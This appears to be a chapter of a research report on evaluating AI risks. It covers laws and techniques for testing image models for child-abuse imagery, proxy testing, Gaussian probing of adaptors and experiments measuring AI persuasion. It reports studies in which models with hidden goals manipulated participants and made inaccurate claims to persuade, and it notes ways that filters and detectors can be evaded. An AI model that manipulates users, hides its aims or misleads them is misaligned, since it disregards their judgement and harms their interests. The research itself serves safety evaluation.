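According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government intends to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities, to test models. AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, police, academics and child-safety groups on the conditions, which should stop images from leaking, define what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025) expects to be eligible. Ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments.

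This design addresses the concern about impostors better than the American proposal does, because working for a company is not enough to gain protection. It can also allow independent testers, whom Pfefferkorn's employment rule would mostly leave out. But developers release new models every few weeks, and each one needs a fresh test, so a handful of authorised organisations could quickly fall behind. If the fees are high, small companies may decide not to test.

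The defence would not make testing compulsory. In January 2026, when an MP asked about a legal requirement to test, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill would ensure developers could test directly and that no option had been ruled out (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some campaigners had already told the BBC that the government needed to do more (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

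Another part of the Act may push companies to test. During the Lords debate, Baroness Doocey cited the view of Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that AI chatbots do not trigger the existing duties on illegal content because the law does not treat a tool as having a mental state. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend those duties to AI services, and requires them to report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already published draft regulations. A company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of illegal images would have a much stronger reason to apply for authorisation.

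The regulations would still leave two limits. First, the defence applies to offences under British law, but many of the largest developers are American. A US company might run the test in its London office, but if an image reached a server or a colleague in California, the US federal ban would presumably apply. Second, AISI acknowledges that checks on a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse afterwards, particularly when offenders can download the model and alter it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new offence concerning image generators is aimed at those offenders, not ordinary developers. Authorised testers would be allowed to possess such altered models to study them, which may be the more valuable half of the defence.

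### Germany and the European Union

European Union law allows member states to create a similar defence. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who do not exist, but it punishes only conduct "without right". Its preamble mentions medical and scientific purposes as possible grounds for a national defence.

German law already has an exemption that might cover testers. Section 184b of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to possess a realistic abusive image or give it to another person, even if the image shows no real event. The section exempts people who are solely carrying out a task of the state, an agreement with a competent public authority, or their professional duties. A developer could argue that its testers are carrying out professional duties, but being the first to test that argument in court would be risky. An agreement with an authority looks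 safer. The code also allows investigators to use wholly artificial images when a case would otherwise be hopeless or much harder to solve.

German criminal law applies to individuals, not to the company that provides the model, although the company can be fined for its managers' offences. An engineer who helped to release a general-purpose generator would normally be guilty of assisting an offender only if she meant to help or knowingly accepted that she was doing so. Careful testing should make either harder to prove, but releasing the model after a bad result might make it easier.

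The EU's Digital Services Act further protects companies that host files for their users. They are not liable for an illegal file until they know about it, and they do not lose this protection merely because they voluntarily search for such files. The rule suits a platform that stores other people's models. It fits much less well when the company's own model generates the illegal image, and it does not protect an employee who generates one in a test.

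## Testing image models without producing illegal images

Developers who are legally barred from generating abusive images can still learn something about an image model's risks in two ways. They can test a proxy concept, a lawful stand-in such as a child wearing glasses, and infer from the result how the model would handle the prohibited content. They can also examine the model's internal calculations and stop before it produces an image.

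### Concept fusion

A model can make abusive images even if its training data contained none. If it has learned what children look like from family photographs and what sex looks like from adult pornography, it may combine the two. Researchers call this concept fusion. Developers therefore cannot make a model safe just by removing known abuse images from its training data.

Proxy testing relies on the same ability. For any two concepts A and B, the inference is:

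the model can depict A, and it can depict B, so it can probably depict A and B together

A model that can draw two concepts separately may not be able to combine them. For example, it might draw horses and staircases well but draw a horse on a staircase badly. Researchers therefore use harmless concepts to find out when a model's ability to draw each concept predicts its ability to combine them.

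Kale and colleagues trained small image models on photographs of faces. Some showed blond people without glasses and others showed people with glasses who were not blond, but none showed both features together. The models still produced images of blond people with glasses. With about 4,000 photographs of blond people and 750 of people with glasses, roughly 0.1% of the outputs combined the two features. With 1,000 photographs of people with glasses, the share rose to 1.5%.

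Those figures measure how often the combination appears when nobody steers the model towards it. In a similar experiment with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards both features, and 27% of the outputs combined them after only 250 photographs of glasses. The hair colour also changed, so steering may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that rates from ordinary use can greatly understate what a determined user could get.

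### Removing children from the training data

A developer could try to prevent fusion by removing one of the concepts from the training data. Thorn and other organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using a child wearing glasses as the proxy. They chose this proxy because glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and can affect whether a viewer takes the person for a child.

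The researchers began by comparing more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9% of the children in one dataset but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a second dataset, it found 87.3%. The researchers removed every flagged picture and trained models from scratch on the rest. They estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset.

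Human raters then judged whether the models' outputs showed a child in glasses. Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, that number is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Removing about 94% of the child images made the combination harder to produce, but the filtered models still produced it often. Their n was at most 12, which means that more than one attempt in five succeeded.

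With the filter, the children in the pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without it. The filter also affected lawful uses, and one filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children, most of the added difficulty disappeared.

A model might still be misused even if a filter removed every image of children from its training data. To imitate such a filter, Creţu and colleagues tested an open-weight model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. At first the model could not draw the character. After further training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 outputs showed the character wearing glasses. In one variant, the researchers gave the character a meaningless name, and the model learned to draw it but could not reliably add the glasses until they had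 trained another part of the model too. A model therefore does not automatically combine a newly learned subject with a feature it already knows, but a persistent user may be able to make it do so. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

### What a harmless stand-in can establish

A proxy test shows that a defence is weak more reliably than it shows that one is strong. If a filter cannot stop a model from drawing a child in glasses within a dozen attempts, a developer has little reason to trust it against abusive imagery. Even if the filter had passed, an offender might still have succeeded with a method the researchers never tried.

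Even a failed test leaves some doubt about whether a model can produce the illegal content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abusive imagery is more complex than a child in glasses, and that they cannot lawfully check whether a model generates both equally well. Their proxy also covers only pictures that show a face, while the law prohibits some that do not. More complex proxies might resemble abusive imagery more closely, but the small models that academics can afford to train may be unable to generate them even without a filter.

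Proxies also bypass the safeguards on a finished product. A commercial image generator will normally draw a child in glasses because the request is allowed. The result is evidence of what the underlying model can do, but not of how well the filters block illegal requests. A developer could test those filters on written requests with the generator disconnected. However, Kale and colleagues warn that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders write, and few organisations have real examples. A regulator therefore could not use a proxy result to estimate how often a product would produce an illegal image.

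### Gaussian probing

According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-weight models. Offenders often specialise these models with an adaptor, a small file of changes that tunes a model to one kind of output. Most adaptors are harmless, such as one that makes a model paint in watercolour. Hosting sites receive enormous numbers of adaptors and rely largely on uploaders' own descriptions of them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a 2026 paper by Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 adaptors on one platform and found detailed training records for only about a fifth of them.

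Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a way to check an adaptor without making a picture. The usual kind of image generator starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a written request, until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing uses the noise but leaves out both the request and the picture:

1. The auditor attaches the adaptor to its base model and feeds in a block of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each block is one probe.
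2. While the model works through its noise-removing steps, the auditor records the activations, which are the numbers passing through a chosen inner layer.
3. The auditor averages the activations over all the steps and all the probes, which gives a single list of numbers for the adaptor.
4. A linear classifier, trained on adaptors whose content is already known, uses that list to label the adaptor as ordinary, adult sexual or child sexual abuse.

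The averaging in the third step is:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)]

Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is probe number j, m is the number of probes and T is the number of steps. Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ) is the list of activations recorded at step t for that probe. Σₜ adds these lists over steps 1 to T, and Σⱼ adds the results over probes 1 to m. Φ(Δ) is the final list of averages, which might be called the adaptor's profile.

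For each category c, the classifier then calculates a score:

score(c) = w(c) · Φ(Δ) + b(c)

Here w(c) is a list of weights, one for each number in the profile, and b(c) is a constant. The classifier learns both during training. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number in the profile and adding up the products. The classifier assigns the adaptor to the category with the highest score.

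Random noise can reveal an adaptor's content because the adaptor changes how the model processes everything, including noise. Image generators normally start from noise, so auditors do not have to guess what future users will type. Since nobody designs the noise probes for a particular adaptor, they should not reflect how its maker trained it.

### Detecting content rather than habits

A classifier might learn to recognise how sexual adaptors are usually trained rather than what they were trained on. If their makers tend to train them for longer, for example, an uploader could evade the classifier by training for less time. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random, and compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that reads a compressed version of the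 adaptor's raw numbers.

Both methods separated the two groups almost perfectly when they had seen examples from every image collection. When the researchers held back whole collections for the test, the raw-number method did better on two of the three image generators. Its higher scores may not mean that it was better at detecting sexual content. The researchers also tested whether each method could tell apart two collections of the same kind, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. On those same two generators, the raw-number method could, while Gaussian probing performed close to chance. The raw-number method had apparently learned the quirks of particular collections, while Gaussian probing responded mainly to whether the content was sexual. On the third generator, Gaussian probing seemed to use both kinds of clue.

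The robustness check used adaptors from a public site, where the sexual ones tended to make larger changes to the model. The researchers trained both classifiers on unaltered adaptors, then tested them on copies adjusted to even out the size of those changes. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sexual adaptor above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The raw-number classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is encouraging, but the check covers only one kind of disguise, and the researchers ask anyone who finds another to tell them privately before publishing it.

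### Eighteen out of eighteen

The researchers tested the method on illegal adaptors that they never possessed. Authorised bodies held them, and the paper does not disclose where they came from or who verified them. The test used 18 adaptors for the smallest of the three generators, 34 for the next and 74 for the largest. Gaussian probing detected every one, while the raw-number method did much worse with so few examples.

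Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an account for MIT News, describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying such models. That is correct for the adaptors in the test, but 18 is a small number. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the upper limit for the true miss rate p at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

The method could therefore miss up to about 15% of illegal adaptors for that generator, and up to about 8% and 4% for the other two.

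Even these limits hold only if the adaptors are independent examples. If one offender made several of them, the classifier could have learned that person's habits from some and recognised them in the rest. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened because the researchers, for good reasons, withheld the details.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Gaussian probing also labelled some lawful adaptors as illegal, including under 1% of the ordinary adaptors for the two smaller generators and 4.21% of those for the largest. Security and computing limits restricted the researchers to four probes on the largest generator, compared with 512 on the others, which may explain part of the difference. The method also flagged roughly 2–4% of the adult sexual adaptors, but some of the flagged ones may have been trained on abuse images.

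A false alarm rate of 4.21% sounds low until one considers how rare illegal adaptors may be. Suppose that a site receives 100,000 uploads and that 1 in 1,000 is illegal, which is an invented figure. The site then has 100 illegal adaptors and 99,900 lawful ones. If the method catches all 100 and wrongly flags 4.21% of the others, it raises about 4,206 false alarms:

share of flags that are correct = 100 ÷ (100 + 4,206) ≈ 2.3%

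| Lawful adaptors wrongly flagged | False alarms | Illegal adaptors flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 100 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

By the rule of three, showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 lawful adaptors without a single mistake.

Many screening systems have this problem, and the usual remedy is to have a person review each flagged case. Reviewing an adaptor this way means generating an image, which only the police may do in the United States, and they would receive about 43 files for every illegal one. If the site instead deleted everything flagged, it would remove 42 lawful adaptors for each illegal one. A more sensible policy would be to hold back a flagged upload while staff check its description and the uploader's other files, and then run a second test that works differently.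 If the second test wrongly flagged 1% of lawful adaptors, and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 42 false alarms would remain and 70% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Africa and colleagues' method is a candidate for that second test. It doesn't run the model at all. In the simplest case, an adaptor changes a layer's output like this:

change in output = γ (a · x) w

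Here x is the layer's input, a is the cue that activates the adaptor, w is what the adaptor adds to the image being generated, and γ is the strength of the effect. An uploader can change the strength or hide the cue behind a secret word, but w has to stay much the same for the adaptor to work. The researchers estimate w for each layer using standard linear algebra and train a classifier on these estimates.

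The researchers trained the method only on a proxy, the apparent age of people in harmless synthetic pictures of faces. It distinguished adaptors trained on children, young people and adults with an average AUROC of 0.993. It did not confidently label any of 627 adaptors on unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes. When the researchers combined it with Gaussian probing on a broader test of seven subjects, the combination did slightly better than either method alone, which suggests that the two methods' mistakes only partly overlap.

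The proxy limits what this second test can do. A classifier that recognises children would presumably also flag an adaptor made to illustrate children's books. Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee success on adaptors that combine children with sexual content. They found two further ways of evading their detector that worked moderately well, and withheld the details.

### Specialisation and capability

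The paper uses Gaussian probing to determine whether somebody trained a particular adaptor directly on abuse material. Zewe describes the method more broadly, writing that it determines whether a model can produce such material. An adaptor that passes may still be dangerous when used with others. A base model without an adaptor may also be able to combine children with sexual content, and Gaussian probing has not yet been shown to detect that.

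The researchers hope to extend the method to base models, but they expect labelled examples of these to be even scarcer. An auditor can compare a suspicious adaptor with a thousand others for the same generator, but each new base model is nearly unique. For now, a developer about to release a new image generator has little more than proxy tests to rely on.

Some newer methods for auditing adaptors don't suit this problem because they produce images at the end. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find an adaptor's hidden subject by searching for the written prompt that best matches the adaptor's changes. The search makes no images, but the method then renders the most promising candidates to confirm the result. This could help a site find adaptors that imitate a celebrity or a copyrighted character,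 but for abuse material the confirmation step would be a crime. Even the search might be risky. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to optimise their probes partly because doing so could count as intent to generate illegal content.

### Does child safety need new techniques?

Kale and colleagues argue that preventing AI-generated abuse material requires new approaches to AI safety. Existing techniques rely on collecting examples of the harm, prompting the model to produce it and retraining the model on its failures. Each of these steps is illegal or tightly restricted for abuse material. Other sensitive fields share only some of these restrictions. For example, medical records are private, but researchers are allowed to create fictional ones.

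Kale and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that developers only need to apply existing methods more rigorously and consistently. On this view, child safety has the same main technical problems as disinformation and extremist content, such as cleaning data, testing against attackers and monitoring a product after release. Kale and colleagues reply that this comparison overlooks the legal and ethical restrictions, which in some cases require entirely new techniques. Other critics would rather focus on existential risks, or on education, victim support and platform liability. Kale and colleagues want investment in several areas at once and think that policy changes must accompany technical work.

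Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation on 14 popular image and video generators and found it for nine. The documentation for only two, both from OpenAI, discussed child sexual abuse material. This suggests that many developers could do more with the methods they already have, although some may have safeguards they haven't documented. Gaussian probing also builds on an existing method, since researchers have long trained linear classifiers on hidden activations. Its new step is to use these classifiers in place of the output altogether, which nobody would have had much reason to do if the output were lawful.

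Changing the law would weaken the argument for new techniques but not remove it. Testers authorised under Britain's new defence could examine a new base model directly, but not every adaptor, because one model-sharing site reports hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month. Hosting sites would still need an automatic method that doesn't require people to look at the images. Kale and colleagues therefore seem to be right that testing needs new techniques, although the case is weaker for data cleaning and monitoring, where much of the problem is uneven effort.

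### Biology and other hazardous outputs

Biologists already use both substitutes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of language models' training data, used only "biothreat proxy knowledge". In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden layers of a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model's outputs suggested that it had learned little about them. Simple linear probes of the hidden layers nevertheless recovered information about virulence and the effects of mutations. The probes did about as well on these tasks as a model trained without such a filter, so a developer who tested only the outputs would have overestimated the protection.

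Biologists can also check such results more easily, because they can compare a probe's predictions with published laboratory measurements. The child-safety researchers had 126 illegal adaptors in total and could not handle any of them. However, a hidden layer may contain information that a person could not use, so a developer would still need an uplift trial to learn whether it offers practical help.

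Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could supplement ordinary testing for biological weapons, cyber attacks and hate speech, mainly by reducing how much harmful output people have to read. Gaussian probing would have to be partly redesigned for chatbots, which do not start from noise. It seems most promising where the output itself is dangerous, as with an abusive image or a genetic sequence. It is poorly suited to manipulation, because the harm depends on how a person responds to the message, which cannot be read from a model's activations.

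## Measuring persuasion and manipulation in experiments with people

Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether a model can manipulate them. They first need to define manipulation, but they do not agree on a definition.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what somebody believes or does, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their aim, offers relevant evidence and lets the other person weigh it. Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), contrasts a model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a bad choice.

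Other definitions distinguish manipulation from persuasion differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, treats manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) hardly separates the two and counts any significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

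Suppose a bank's chatbot has secret instructions to sell one of the bank's funds. It tells a customer only true and relevant things about the fund, and she buys it. Under the *DISARM* definition, this is manipulation because the chatbot hid its aim. Under Shanghai AI Lab's definition, it depends on how far her opinion moved, and under the AI Act, it depends on how much harm she is likely to suffer. By hiding its aim, the chatbot also fails DeepMind's standard for rational persuasion, but DeepMind's test would probably not detect this because it covers tactics such as false promises and appeals to guilt. Two developers could therefore publish very different manipulation scores for the same chatbot.

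DeepMind's researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. A manipulative attempt wrongs a person even if it fails, because it disregards her judgement. If it succeeds, it may also lead her to do something against her interests. They therefore measure separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy).

### Why refusals are a poor measure

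Most of the safety benchmarks described earlier count a refusal as a success. This works badly for persuasion because the text alone may not show whether it is harmful. A charity and a fraudster might both ask for a moving appeal on behalf of hungry children, and a model could write the same appeal for both, so the harm depends on where the money goes.

A refusal test also misses manipulation that nobody asked for. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model which view to promote without telling it to manipulate anyone, it used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies.

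Refusals are a reasonable measure for the few subjects on which any persuasive message would be unacceptable, such as recruitment for a terrorist group. According to King, DeepMind tests its safeguards on terrorism and child safety separately from its work on manipulation.

### The standard experiment

The usual experiment is a randomised trial like those that measure uplift, but it measures opinions instead of success at a task. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. One group then talks to a model that argues for the statement, while the control group has a conversation about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

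effect = average change with the persuasive model − average change in the control group

Suppose that each group has 400 people and starts with an average rating of 45. The persuaded group rises to 57 and the control group to 47, perhaps because answering the question made people think about it. The effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval is:

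10 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 10 ± 2.8

The first rating makes the experiment more precise. Without it, the researchers could compare only the final ratings, which vary more because people start from different positions. If the final ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error would be 4.2 points instead of 2.8.

The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. An effect of 10 points could mean everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. For a harm such as talking people out of medical treatment, the second case would be much worse.

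### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each experiment covered one country and one subject. In the public policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, one more effective and one with fewer side effects.

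About a third of the participants read one-sided arguments on cards they turned over on screen, instead of talking to a model. Another third had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and was instructed not to deceive. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

The researchers measured belief in two ways. Participants who started neutral or on the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its position. Those who started opposed counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint. The researchers also tested behaviour in two ways. In one test, participants could take a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the other, they could give up some or all of a small bonus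 to make a donation, an investment or a trial purchase. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative model and 328 did not, while the figures for the cards were 99 and 489:

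odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.76

The shares were 49% and 17%, so the outcome was just under three times as likely, not nearly five times. The table gives the shares for all three groups and the odds ratio for the manipulative model compared with the cards. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
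|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
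| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model had its largest advantage over the cards in finance, and it generally changed beliefs more than behaviour. In health it had no clear effect on behaviour, and the model given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants in the health experiments found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than participants in the other experiments did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects may have made it stick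 closely to the information it was given.

They also point out that the cards worked unusually well in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The manipulative model changed the minds of 55% of the opposed participants in health, compared with 49% in public policy, although the health experiments used a slightly easier definition of changing sides. Its advantage was smaller in health because the cards alone changed 46% of minds there and only 31% in public policy. A reader who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that people are hard to manipulate about supplements, when they may be easy to sway even with cards alone.

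The results also differed by country for every outcome in every domain, mostly because participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the United States. In policy and health, for instance, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay for something but less likely to strengthen their views. A developer that tested only in the other two countries would have missed these differences.

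### More tactics, same result

An automated grader searched the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of replies with at least one tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change any of the four public-policy outcomes. How often the model used these tactics (its propensity) therefore did not reliably predict how much it influenced people (its efficacy).

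*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues that is consistent with this. Chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even without being told which tactics to use.

DeepMind's finding has limits. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate did strengthen the views of more people, and in health it also caused more people to change sides. But the researchers had validated their grader only on public policy and did not count tactics in the other domains, so they cannot say whether extra tactics caused those changes. The grader is also unreliable on difficult cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline ones.

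Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the use of the tactic and its apparent failure.

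A single manipulation score combining all these results could easily mislead. Suppose a developer retrained the manipulative model and cut its propensity, the share of replies that are manipulative, from 30% to 9%. If it then behaved like the model that had only a goal, 39% of people would still sign the petition, compared with 40% before. An average across domains would also hide the large effects in finance. Developers would do better to report propensity and efficacy separately for each domain and country, and to compare the worst result with any threshold, such as DeepMind's exploratory one for harmful manipulation.

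### Facts as a tool of persuasion

In the largest experiments on political persuasion, models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with checkable claims, a method that DeepMind's list of tactics does not include. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals tailored to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

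Two factors that people often worry about mattered less. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Further training for persuasion could do more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive model without getting past a large developer's safeguards.

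The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

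The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. In one test, when the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may therefore be a by-product of making many claims quickly. They still matter for evaluation, because a model that misinforms people politely and at length could get a good score on a propensity test that checks for tactics such as guilt and fear. Experimenters should check whether the model's claims are true as well as measure changes in attitude.

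### Lasting effects and real behaviour

People may also revert to their old opinion soon after the experiment. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months after a conversation about a British policy. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

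In the same study, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers made AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received further coaching. This again suggests that the quantity of information matters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

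What people do matters more than the opinions they report on a scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support real causes, such as nuclear disarmament. People counted as having signed a petition only if they entered their name and email address on the petition website. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

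In the first experiment, the conversations' effects on attitudes and on signatures were almost uncorrelated (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type). With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.47 and 0.55, so the result does not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. The second experiment gives more direct evidence that the two effects can differ. Of its eight strategies, the one that relied on information about the issue changed attitudes most but was the least effective at getting signatures. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support a cause, and got signatures mainly from existing supporters.

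A developer that wants to know whether a model can make people act therefore has to measure action. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either. The experiment gives little evidence that one conversation changes lasting habits, but a fraudster or a campaign in its final week may need only one action.

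### Cheaper substitutes

The four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Few developers could run such experiments for every release, and many evaluators therefore use cheaper substitutes for human participants. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists several approaches, including models that score arguments, simulated conversation partners, expert ratings and games.

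Simulated people are the most obvious replacement, but the evidence for them is poor. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Each pair contained one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. A random guess would have been right half the time, and the best model was right 58.9% of the time. Researchers often express this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

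kappa = (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The models agreed with one another much more than with the human posters, so a panel of simulated people could be unanimous and still wrong. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, a serious weakness in a test for manipulation. However, predicting one person's reaction is harder than predicting an average, so a simulation could fail this test and still rank two models correctly. Researchers would need human results to show that.

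Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a model, the share of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the tested model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. Part of the increase may come from more aggressive instructions, which the researchers could use because no real person would read the replies. The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but produced much higher rates. It might therefore help a developer compare two versions of a model, but not estimate how often real users will encounter manipulation.

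Shanghai AI Lab tests persuasion on both simulated voters and 8,913 people, which is the right kind of design for checking a simulation. But its main measure for people is the difference between their first and last ratings. Unless evaluators subtract the change in a control group, they cannot separate the model's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

Games between models are further removed from real persuasion. In 2024, when OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a risk, one of its tests had a model play a con artist and try to persuade another model to give it money. Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns had a similar weakness because the targets were copies of Claude. A model that wins such a game may have exploited a weakness that people do not share, so a win is weak evidence about persuading people until someone compares the results with a human experiment.

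Models that score arguments have a better record, at least when researchers train them on human reactions. The scoring model in the *Science* study was trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people, and new participants changed their minds more when it chose the replies, by 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. The method still requires a large experiment with people, and it might fail on a newer model that persuades in a different way.

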